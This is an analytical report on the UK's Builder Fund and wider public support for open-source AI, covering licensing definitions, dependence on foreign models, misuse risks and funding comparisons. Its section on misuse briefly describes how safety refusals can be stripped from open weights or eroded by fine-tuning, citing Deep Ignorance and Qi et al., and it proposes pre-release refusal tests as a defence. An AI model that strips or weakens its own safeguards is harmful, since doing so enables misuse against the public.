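- They must say where to find data that is public but may later disappear.
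- They must also say where to get data that others can obtain, including for a fee.
- If they can't share data, such as patients' records, they must describe it in enough detail for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

The same test applies to a model released without an application. A model whose weights anyone can download, but which comes without data information or training code, is therefore open-weight but not open source. While OSI was drafting the definition, volunteers tried it on existing models. Those that passed included Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, and a few others, including BLOOM, would probably have passed with different legal terms. The trial only tested the definition's wording, since OSI does not certify models.

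Some of the sharpest critics wanted a stricter rule. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argued that the public can't reproduce a system whose training data is missing. In Kühn's view, OSI weakened the requirement because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and so let the first companies in the field set the standard. Kühn wanted OSI to publish recommendations and wait perhaps a decade for a firm definition. A similar proposal at Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, would have ruled that models released without their original training data fail the project's free software guidelines. Eight developers seconded it, but Debian's *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) lists it as withdrawn.

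The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives two legal reasons. Patients may agree to the use of their records for training but not to their publication, and European copyright law allows some training on protected works but doesn't allow anyone to redistribute them. This is a good argument for medical tools but a weaker one for general language models, since OSI itself praises Ai2 in the report for developing models trained entirely on open datasets.

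Other critics think a separate definition for AI was a mistake. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, told FOSS Force (*Avoid OSAID*, 2025) that openness is only meaningful for individual components, such as software, data and weights, because each has its own rights and licences. OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" where it can. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, pointed out that a year after OSI set out to reduce "openwashing" (calling something open source when it isn't), it was still the main problem. OSI agrees that many people still call AI "open source" when only the weights are open, but it insists that a system is either open source or not, with no degrees in between.

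Brock's approach is the most practical for a team with a tool to release. A council learns more from a list of what is published, and under which licence, than from the label "open source". A threshold is more useful to a funder, because without one almost any project can claim to qualify.

### An open application on an open-weight model

Codeborough's own code is open source by the ordinary software definition. The complete system meets OSI's definition of open-source AI only if NVIDIA provides, on suitable terms, the parameters, training code and data information for the version of Nemotron the team used. The optional ElevenLabs voice comes from an online service, so a user who wants a fully open tool would have to leave it off.

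Fine-tuning would not change the result. Suppose a team adapts an open-weight model to council services and publishes the new weights and all its training examples and code. The new model still fails if the original developer kept information about its training data private, because most of what the model learned came from that earlier training. The team could start from a fully open model such as Olmo 3 or Apertus, though the results might be somewhat weaker. Otherwise, the accurate description is "an open-source application built on an open-weight model".

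The government probably means only this by "open-source AI tools", Alford's phrase for what the Builder Fund supports. Many of the tools the hackathon was designed to produce could fail to meet OSI's definition because of someone else's decision about the base model.

### Whether the fund requires publication

The government has published no licence or publication condition for the Builder Fund. Neither Alford's post nor DSIT's press release includes a list of approved licences, a release deadline, or a rule on whether fine-tuned models must be public. Conditions could still appear in the formal offer letter, where UKRI puts the terms of a Gateway award.

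The general terms for Isambard-AI require users to share their results. The University of Bristol says that "all results must be freely made available for wider societal benefit" and that users must pass on useful results to the public. The university claims no rights over users' material. Under Isambard's grant terms, intellectual property normally belongs to whoever generates it, so a team would normally own its model but may have to share it.

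The terms don't make clear how much a user must share. A research paper might be enough, because the terms don't mention source code or weights and don't specify a licence for users' work. But they count computational results as part of a user's material, and a model trained on the machine is arguably such a result. A company that plans to sell access to its model should settle with UKRI, in writing, what it must share and how the ban on commercial use applies, since that ban seems inconsistent with the routes for businesses.

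Teams also have to credit the machine in their publications. The University of Bristol's *Acknowledgements* gives a paper to cite and a statement to include. The access terms require written consent before a team uses the university's logo in publicity.

The fund would have done better to set a short public condition requiring teams to release their application code and evaluations under an approved licence by the end of the award, and their weights too unless they give a safety or privacy reason. Under the published rules, a team could apparently use 20,000 GPU-hours, publish a short report, and keep the improved tool to itself.

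### What the public gets from openness

The first argument for spending public money on open tools is cost. In *UK's Going for Gold on AI*, an article for OpenUK, Lwin (2026) points out that people can use and develop open technology together without paying licence fees. The cost of running open models also fell between sixfold and fiftyfold over three years, according to a Mozilla finding cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. But closed models have become cheaper too, and a council still has to pay for staff and hosting, so free weights don't guarantee a lower bill.

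Reuse across public bodies could save much more than licence fees. As an invented example, suppose a service finder costs £60,000 to build and £10,000 to adapt to a new area. Twenty councils that each build their own would spend £1.2 million. If one builds it and the other 19 adapt it, they would spend £250,000. The saving depends on adaptation being much cheaper than building, and many shared tools cost more to adapt than expected. An open licence would not fill the gaps in Codeborough's map, for example, because the missing councils would still have to publish their data.

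Open code gives a public body, such as a council, more control over its tool. If the original team loses interest, the council can hire another programmer to continue the work. It can also run the tool on its own machines, so that residents' questions aren't sent to an outside company.

Outsiders can already scrutinise the two winners whose code is public. The polling-station problem and the outdated mast data appear on their pages but not in DSIT's descriptions. However, a small council tool may attract no outside readers. In OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), Hannah Foxwell, who runs a community for people learning about AI, says many maintainers now face a flood of poor AI-generated contributions, which take time to review. A team can publish its code and still refuse changes, since anyone who disagrees can make a separate version.

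The savings go mostly to users. Mozilla found that open models account for 20% of AI usage, measured in tokens, but only 4% of the revenue. This is a reason for the state to support developers of useful open work, since the market pays them poorly, and to support maintenance, which grants of GPU-hours don't cover.

### Dependence on other people's models

Even if an application is open, Britain still depends on whoever trains the base model. The hackathon encouraged teams to use NVIDIA's models, with a prize for the best use of Nemotron. NVIDIA's *Hack for Impact* page, for a contest of the same name in San Jose, also combines its open models with its hardware. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to give models away, since developers need chips to run them.

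The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. OpenUK (2026) described Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, as "challenging the best frontier models". According to Lwin, China has had a public open-source strategy for eight years, and openness helps it spread its technology and gain influence. British developers who build on these models get excellent software for free, but decisions about what to train next are made in China.

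This dependence is milder than relying on an online service. Once a hospital has downloaded a model, the developer can't switch it off or raise its price, and the weights don't send data anywhere by themselves. But outsiders who have only the weights can't tell everything the model learned. It may have inherited a political slant or a hidden fault, which matters little in an app that finds public toilets but much more in a tool that briefs officials.

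Future updates are less certain, because a developer can stop releasing weights at any time, and the old model then slowly falls behind. In February, Lwin reported rumours that Meta was turning to closed models. The British government had suggested Meta's Llama models to its open-source fellows. If the rumours are true, the existing Llama weights would still work, but a public service built on them would have to get its next model from another developer.

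Fully open models offer more protection because others have what they need to repair or retrain them. A British team could continue the work if Ai2 stopped, but retraining even the smaller Olmo 3 model would take more compute than the whole Builder Fund provides.

Isambard-AI's GPUs come from NVIDIA and Zenith's from AMD, both American companies. Software that runs on either gives its owner some bargaining power over suppliers, but no protection if the United States restricts both. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), advocates of digital sovereignty stress the strategic risk of relying on overseas providers, while others think complete independence is unrealistic and favour international collaboration and open technology.

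The independence of a small public tool can be judged by how long each part would take to replace. A council can replace the programmer in weeks, and the base model in days if the team has kept the application separate from the model and published a good evaluation. It can't replace the chips with British ones, but the chips it already owns will keep working. That much independence is worthwhile for a library finder, and a team can cheaply increase it by testing the tool on two base models from different countries before release.

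### Misuse, and why a release is final

Anyone can copy published weights, so a developer who discovers a danger later can't recall them. Users can also remove the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. And when someone runs a model privately, the developer can't see misuse or cut off the user's access.

British evidence suggests that these risks are growing as open models improve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, used outside data to estimate that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model with safeguards could be available to download within a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review with its secretariat at AISI, found that open weights bring substantial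 benefits for research and for people with few resources. It also warned that safeguards on open models are easier to remove, and that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace.

To look for a remedy, AISI researchers worked with the research group EleutherAI to train models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that the filtered models resisted determined attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training, and lost none of their other measured abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Developers also have to apply the method during the original training, so a team that downloads a finished model can't add it.

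In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were already using cheap open models in cyberattacks. The agency had expected in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) that the danger would come mainly from improvements to existing techniques.

This evidence supports both sides. Attackers use open models, but they also misuse closed ones, so keeping weights private would not stop them all. Openness also helps defenders. A hospital can use a local model to examine its own software without sending the code to a supplier, and researchers can study weights directly. AISI publishes its testing platform, Inspect, as open source. But defenders have to act on what they find, and an old hospital system may stay unrepaired for months.

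The other reply is that a release should be judged by what it adds to the models already available. If a stronger model is already free to download, another weak one gives a criminal nothing useful. This works for judging a single project, but it can mislead when everyone relies on it, because each developer can justify a release by comparing it with the last one while the overall risk rises. This reasoning also fails for a small model with unusual expertise, which may be more dangerous in its field than a much larger general one.

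OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) recounts a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that very capable open biology models could help people create new pathogens. OpenUK replied that open source threatens OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. AISI's work on a remedy for open models suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

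Hardly any of this applies to Codeborough, because publishing a program that uses an existing model to find libraries gives attackers no new ability. The Builder Fund can't pay for a frontier model, so the risk to watch for is a specialised model. For example, a team with 10,000 GPU-hours could fine-tune a strong open-weight model to find software faults, and would have to consider who else could use it. UKRI and DSIT should therefore look at a project's subject as well as the size of its award.

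### Checks before release

The work should be in proportion to what the release adds.

| Release | Main concern | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Application code with an existing model | Wrong answers, passwords left in the code | Security scan, accuracy tests, list of known faults |
| Model fine-tuned on public text | Weakened safeguards, copyright | The same, plus a comparison with the base model on harmful requests |
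| Model fine-tuned on private records | Personal details in its answers | The same, plus privacy tests and a decision on whether to release it at all |
| New general model, or one specialised in biology or hacking | Serious misuse | Independent expert testing before any weights are public |

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). A team should therefore run the same misuse tests on the base model and its fine-tuned version. If the fine-tuned version does noticeably worse, the team can add examples of proper refusals to the training data and retrain, or publish the application without the model.

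Models can repeat parts of their training data, so they need a separate test for privacy leaks. Developers can add invented records to the training data, each with a made-up name and number, and then ask the trained model to complete them. If it produces the invented numbers, it may also reveal real ones. Passing does not prove that the model is safe, since another question might still draw out a real record. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warns in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that attackers may be able to recover personal data from a model or work out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. These risks are another reason for WaitWise to train on invented patients.

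Developers have to check copyright before training. In a written answer in April 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd said that training AI on copyright works in the UK requires a licence unless an exception applies. AIRR users who break their conditions can lose their access and hours. If a third party makes a claim over someone's use of AIRR, the University of Bristol also requires the user's organisation to cover the university's costs, which could be serious for a small company with no income.

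The government's most relevant guidance on release is DSIT's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Developers who follow it test systems before release, document their data and models, and check that outputs do not reveal private training data. They also publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let users confirm that a downloaded file is the original. The guidance is about security, so following it does not show whether a library finder gives the right opening hours. Nothing published for the Builder Fund requires teams to follow it.

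A short document can cover most of the rest. It should name the base model and its version, describe the data, give the test results, including failures, and state what the tool should not be used for. The code of practice also asks developers to publish a way to report security faults. A small team can use one monitored email address for both security reports and ordinary errors, such as an out-of-date polling station address. The email address should belong to the project rather than to one member, who may have left by the time a council finds a fault.

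## Judging the aim of leading in open-source AI

Narayan announced the aim in February 2026, some months before the fund, when he said Britain would become "the home of global open-source AI talent". The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) quoted the line with approval. By June the phrase was "go-to destination", which Computer Weekly shortened to "top spot". The government set no measure of success, but several signs of it could be checked.

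### Signs that could be checked

The best figures so far are for contributors. About 13,000 people in the UK contribute to open-source generative AI projects on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code. The US has about 80,000 and India about 30,000, according to *Capability, control and growth*, by the policy consultancy Public First. It also puts China, Hong Kong, Germany and Japan ahead of the UK, which would make the UK seventh at best.

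Population explains much of the gap. Britain has roughly 190 of these contributors per million people, against about 235 in the US and 20 in India. That is a good result for a medium-sized country, but Britain is not catching up. Public First puts growth at 6% in the UK and 32% in India, and OpenUK's broader count of open-source developers rose 7% in a year, ITPro reported. A rising British share of the world's contributors would be a fair test of the aim. The Builder Fund can hardly affect that share directly, since sixteen teams of five would be 80 people, or 0.6% of the current British total.

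Widely used British models and tools would be a more visible sign of leadership. The number of other projects built on a model is a better measure of use than downloads, because developers rarely build on something they don't use. Deciding what counts as British is harder. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and releases the open-weight Gemma models, but its owner is American and its staff work in several countries. Among public bodies' tools, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing platform, Inspect, is a good example of a British tool that developers abroad also use.

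A model can also be British without being open. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the British company Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others during London Tech Week to build a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI. If the model succeeds, it will be evidence of British skill in AI, but it will count towards the open-source aim only if Cosine lets other people download and change it.

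The number of maintainers paid for their work would show whether Britain is a good place to do it long term. The Builder Pack funds very little of this work, with one stipend of £10,000. If the £500,000 had been cash, it could have paid six developers £75,000 each for a year. The Tony Blair Institute wants the state to treat the maintenance of open-source tools as critical infrastructure. It suggests flexible fellowships for maintainers and cooperation with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on widely used open software.

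For public bodies, the number to publish is how many councils, hospitals and departments still use an open AI tool a year after installing it. Public First's late-2025 survey of 541 senior decision-makers gives a rough comparison from business. It found that a third of firms had adopted an open-source AI tool, and that 28% of large firms had built on someone else's open tool, compared with 15% of small and medium-sized ones. These figures may be quite inaccurate, because directors don't always know what licence their software has. Public bodies could give more reliable figures from their own records.

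The last sign, builders moving to Britain or leaving it, is closest to the wording of the aim. Kendall, then the technology secretary, offered some encouraging evidence in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, the day before Narayan announced the fund. She said that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all opening or expanding offices in Britain, and that almost half of Europe's venture capital so far in 2026 had gone to British companies. But these three companies keep their best models closed, and venture capitalists fund closed products as readily as open ones. It would be more useful to record each year where the maintainers of the few hundred most used open-source AI projects live.

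The Builder Fund gives a foreign maintainer little reason to move to the UK, since only people who had already attended the London hackathon could apply. AIRR's rule that projects take place in the UK ties the work to Britain for only a few months. Sovereign AI offers more direct help, reimbursing visa costs when companies it supports recruit researchers and engineers from abroad, according to its *Procurement* page. That page's examples of support do not include a Builder Fund award.

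### Beside other British support

The government announced a £750 million supercomputer in the same week as the Builder Fund. The table compares the fund with this machine and three other kinds of public support. The third column uses the government's stated value of £500,000, except for the open access call, where it compares GPU-hours.

| Support | Size | Multiple of the Builder Fund | Must recipients release their work openly? |
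|---|---|---|---|
| Builder Fund | 160,000 GPU-hours, over £500,000 | 1 | Only for open-source tools, but no published licence or deadline |
| New AIRR supercomputer | £750 million | 1,500 | No such condition in the notice to possible hosts |
| Sovereign AI's compute for start-ups | About £20 million a year, since doubled | 40 a year, or about 80 after doubling | No such condition listed |
| AI open access call | Up to 8 million GPU-hours | 50 | No such condition in the guidance |
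| Oxford and UCL laboratories | £60 million over six years, plus compute | 120 | Both plan open work, but no condition reported |

Only the Builder Fund is limited to open-source projects. The other answers have two caveats. An offer letter can add conditions, and Isambard-AI requires all its users to share results, though the requirement is loosely worded.

The new supercomputer will come too late for this summer's teams. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine, schedules the first phase for early 2028 and the full service for the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT plans to spend £350 million on established hardware and the data centre, and £400 million on newer chips designed for inference. The machine is meant to run large numbers of AI agents as well as train models, which would suit the kind of software the hackathon produced.

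The multiple of 1,500 makes the Builder Fund look worse than it is. The £750 million pays for a machine that thousands of people, including open-source developers, may use, while the fund is a small share of machines the state has already bought. The new computer could also do a lot for open-source AI. DSIT keeps control of who gets time on it, so ministers could set aside 1% of that time for projects that publish their code and models. Based on the computer's construction cost, that share would be worth £7.5 million, or 15 times the Builder Fund.

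Sovereign AI's compute offer has drawn heavy demand from start-ups. Sovereign AI doubled the compute available after the first three months of applications. The 200 or so requests totalled more than 67 million GPU-hours, an average of about 335,000 each, which is twice the whole Builder Fund. Isambard-AI could provide only about 48 million GPU-hours in a year if every chip ran without a break, so the applicants asked for nearly a year and a half of the entire machine.

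Sovereign AI did not give the size of the doubled allocation in hours. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the original offer at around £20 million a year. At the Builder Fund's price of about £3.13 per hour, twice that amount would buy almost 13 million GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what the start-ups requested. Some probably asked for more than they needed, since there was no penalty for a large request. Even so, British AI companies clearly want free compute. Sovereign AI allows up to 1 million hours per start-up, so one company can get six times as much as all the Builder Fund teams together.

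For the open access call, the UK government set criteria of ambition, novelty and credible research results. Developers of open tools could apply, but the government didn't ask assessors to score applicants higher for planning to publish their code or models.

The Oxford and UCL laboratories are the closest match to Narayan's aim. The government is giving them £60 million over six years and access to computing power worth tens of millions more, according to Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*. UCL's laboratory, SoFair, works with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh universities on alternatives to the few designs that most current AI uses. Its leader, David Barber, promises "a new generation of open-source models" and less dependence on a few providers. Oxford's laboratory, Bold, is looking for ways to build AI that learns with less data and computing power. Its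 systems are to be open too, and its researchers want to turn them into tools for workplaces and public services.

These are still plans, and fundamental research often yields only papers for years before it produces anything a council could use. But six years of funding lets the laboratories hire people and try ideas that may fail. If either laboratory finds a way to train models with much less compute, small teams everywhere will benefit, and a future award of 10,000 GPU-hours could support much more work than it does now.

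Two later programmes put money into British companies. In December the government awarded Fractile, OLIX and Lumai contracts worth £146.8 million for British AI chips for use in AIRR (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). In August it opened a £100 million scheme to buy new AI systems from start-ups (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The start-ups keep the intellectual property they create.

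The Chancellor also added £60 million to Sovereign AI's investment fund in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That increase alone is 120 times the value of the Builder Fund. Judging by its spending, the government's main aim is to build British AI companies and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Open-source AI can help with both, but a British company with a closed model would also serve those aims.

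### What other countries pay for

Britain is not alone in offering free or cheap public compute. The European Union's AI factories also give start-ups time on public supercomputers, and the EU had chosen 19 sites for these factories by October 2025. The most useful comparisons are with countries where public support has already led to a model that others can download.

| Country | Public support | What developers released |
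|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 6 million GPU-hours for the largest Apertus model | Weights, training data and code |
| United States | $75 million for a project led by Ai2 (2025) | Weights, training data and code for the Olmo models |
| India | ₹10,372 crore, about £1 billion, for its whole AI programme (2024) | Weights of Sarvam AI's models |
| United Kingdom | 160,000 GPU-hours in the Builder Fund | Two winning prototypes, built before any award |

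Switzerland is the best example for a country that can't outspend the US or China. Its public universities trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer with the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI. At the Builder Fund's price per GPU-hour, the compute for the largest Apertus model would be worth about £19 million, about a fortieth of the budget for the new AIRR machine. Salaries and failed experiments cost extra, but Britain could afford a project of that size.

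In the US, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million (about £56 million) in August 2025 to a project in which Ai2 develops open models for science, and NVIDIA added support worth $77 million. The public money can have contributed little to Olmo 3, which came out only three months later. The government was backing a laboratory that already had experienced staff, years of private funding from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and a record of training and releasing complete models.

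India's programme is far broader, and most of its money is not specifically for open models. By late 2025 it offered researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 GPUs, about seven times as many as Isambard-AI, at a subsidised price of around ₹65 (55p) an hour. Sarvam AI used this compute to train models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and released their weights in March 2026. AIRR is free for British users, but India's programme can supply GPUs to many more teams at the same time.

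Public First also praises France for backing Mistral, which has released many open-weight models, though usually without the training data. It links this support to Mistral's multi-billion valuation and to the growth of Paris as a centre for AI laboratories. Private investors and France's strong mathematics education probably contributed a lot to both. Still, France has a company that developers around the world associate with open models, and Public First found no equivalent in Britain.

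Switzerland and the US backed institutions with enough people to train a model, publish it and improve it. Britain now has something similar in the Oxford and UCL laboratories, which have more public money than the US grant provided to Ai2. The Builder Fund instead supports people who turn existing models into useful tools. That is reasonable for a small fund, but it won't give Britain a model that developers elsewhere build on.

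People who want Britain to lead in open-source AI disagree about whether it needs its own rival to ChatGPT. The Tony Blair Institute thinks building one would be a mistake, because the country can't match American and Chinese spending. It instead proposes a national open-source AI laboratory, which would adapt existing models for fields such as health, build tools that departments can share, and maintain important open software. The institute would create the laboratory by expanding i.AI, so the Builder Fund's mentors would become part of a permanent body with long-term funding.

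This is a better plan for the hackathon's tools than a single round of GPU-hours, since the laboratory could maintain them after the developers move on. The institute is right about the cost of competing at the frontier, but Apertus shows that a country can train a complete open model for much less. Such a model would probably perform worse than the free Chinese ones, but it might still be worth having for the experience of training it and for public services that need to know what went into the training data.

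### Critics and their interests

Whitehurst of Sopra Steria welcomed the Builder Fund. His doubts about data limits and the small home market mainly concerned AI companies that need large, diverse datasets or work across borders. His company sells IT services, including to British public bodies, so it could gain from the larger systems and staff training he also recommends.

His point about the small home market is weaker for open-source tools than for commercial ones, because a developer who publishes a tool on GitHub can reach users in any country without a sales office. The data problem is more serious, as Codeborough's missing boroughs show.

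Public First wants Britain to loosen its rules on data as well. It proposes clearer law on using personal data to fine-tune models, and suggests that Britain lags behind countries that let companies train AI on copyrighted works. Meta commissioned the report, and easier access to data would help Meta as well as small British developers. In it, Public First gives little attention to the writers and artists whose work companies would use.

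Public First's advice on compute closely resembles the Builder Fund. It suggests reserving part of AIRR for British firms that train or adapt open models, including those that build applications. It estimates that this could add over £50 million to the economy. Most of that would come from building and running the extra data centres that open-source AI would need, so the figure is little guide to how useful the resulting tools would be.

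Public First's tax proposal is more interesting because it would pay only for work that companies agree to release. A firm would get a 10% credit on its spending on open-source AI research if it published agreed parts of the product under a recognised licence. Public First puts the cost at £69 million a year and expects the credit to raise annual spending on this research from £694 million to £871 million. That forecast assumes open-source AI companies would respond to the credit as firms generally respond to research tax relief. Some companies would probably claim the credit for code they were going to publish anyway.

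In July, OpenUK called for a British counterpart to the Linux Foundation and argued that the government's plans to rebuild industry need a focus on open source (Saran, 2026, *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*). The Linux Foundation is an American non-profit, funded largely by companies, that gives open-source projects a legal home. It can hold a project's money and trademarks so that the project doesn't depend on one person or firm.

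A British version could meet Builder Fund teams' current need for a host organisation. If it met UKRI's rules, developers without a university or company could apply for compute through it, and it could keep a project's accounts and passwords when a founder leaves. But British projects can already join the Linux Foundation, which has a European branch, so a new body would need to offer something more, such as wages for maintainers. Its design would also need close scrutiny, because OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, could expect influence over it or even a role in running it.

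The Council for Science and Technology has less of a commercial stake, since its job is to advise the prime minister and cabinet. It wrote to Narayan in July, and the government published the letter on 19 October. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that the council warned Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. The council wants the government to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment, and decide where dependence on foreign suppliers is acceptable.

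The Council for Science and Technology defines AI sovereignty as enough influence over AI to meet national goals, gain from the technology and withstand pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The council wants Britain to keep its access to leading foreign models while testing British ones in public services, with time on national supercomputers for the trials. It also suggests that ministers consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute. The institute would presumably gain funding and influence from the project.

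The advice about trials points to a weakness in the Builder Fund, which gives teams compute but doesn't require any hospital or council to try what they build. Before the fund existed, *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a report from Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, made a similar point. It advised the government to connect the development of open models with public compute and with institutions that would adopt the models. The government could have required each team to name a public body willing to run a trial, at very little cost.

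Business groups also want a larger and more coherent programme. In October, Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, had called the government's approach too fragmented. A month earlier, technology executives had asked for £20 billion, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. Their companies could receive some of that money, so the figure is best treated as an opening bid. The complaint about fragmentation is easier to accept, since the summer's changes split even the small Builder Pack between departments.

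### The case for small awards

The best reply to these critics is that the Builder Fund costs very little and may find people the larger schemes miss. In June, Kendall compared the government's AI policy with British Olympic funding, which goes mostly to the sports most likely to win medals. That approach can work well for established companies, but it relies on someone else to find and train beginners.

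The larger schemes leave a gap. A small group of volunteers who want to improve a library finder and have no plans for a large business would be a poor match for the open access call, Sovereign AI or the university laboratories. Gateway's awards are the right size, but its novelty test would count against such a group.

One successful project could justify the whole fund, even if the other fifteen failed. In the invented example of 20 councils sharing one service finder, the public would save £950,000, nearly twice the fund's stated value.

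The saving counts only if the award caused it. If the successful team would have got the same hours through Gateway, or needed only a desktop computer, the saving would have happened anyway. The £500,000 also leaves out the time officials spend checking each team, the time mentors give, and the loss to other researchers, who can't use the same GPU-hours. A few weeks of staff time would add substantially to the cost of a £31,000 award.

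Teams that receive a small award will also need further support. For some, the next step could be the £100 million procurement scheme, which is meant for teams that have a working demonstration and need a first customer. One of its challenges, on the safe use of AI agents, gives preference to solutions built on open-source frameworks. The government could tell Builder Fund teams about these competitions and help them apply, but it has not announced any link between the schemes.

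To test whether small awards work, the government could follow all the hackathon teams, including those that won no award. After a year, it would record which tools still had an active maintainer, which ones a public body was using, and what other support each team had found. It should publish the failures too, since they would help the next group of applicants.

One funding round would not be enough to show whether the compute helped. Suppose 12 of 40 teams receive compute, and a year later three of those 12 have a tool in public use, compared with three of the other 28. The funded teams' success rate would be more than twice as high, but with so few teams the difference could easily be luck. Officials may also have picked the teams that were most likely to succeed anyway.

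Several rounds, open to developers who can't attend a hackathon, would provide much better evidence. If there were more good applicants than awards, the government could choose among them by lottery, as UKRI already does in part for Gateway, and compare the winners with those who missed out. Six rounds of the current size would use compute worth about £3 million, or 0.4% of the budget for the new supercomputer.
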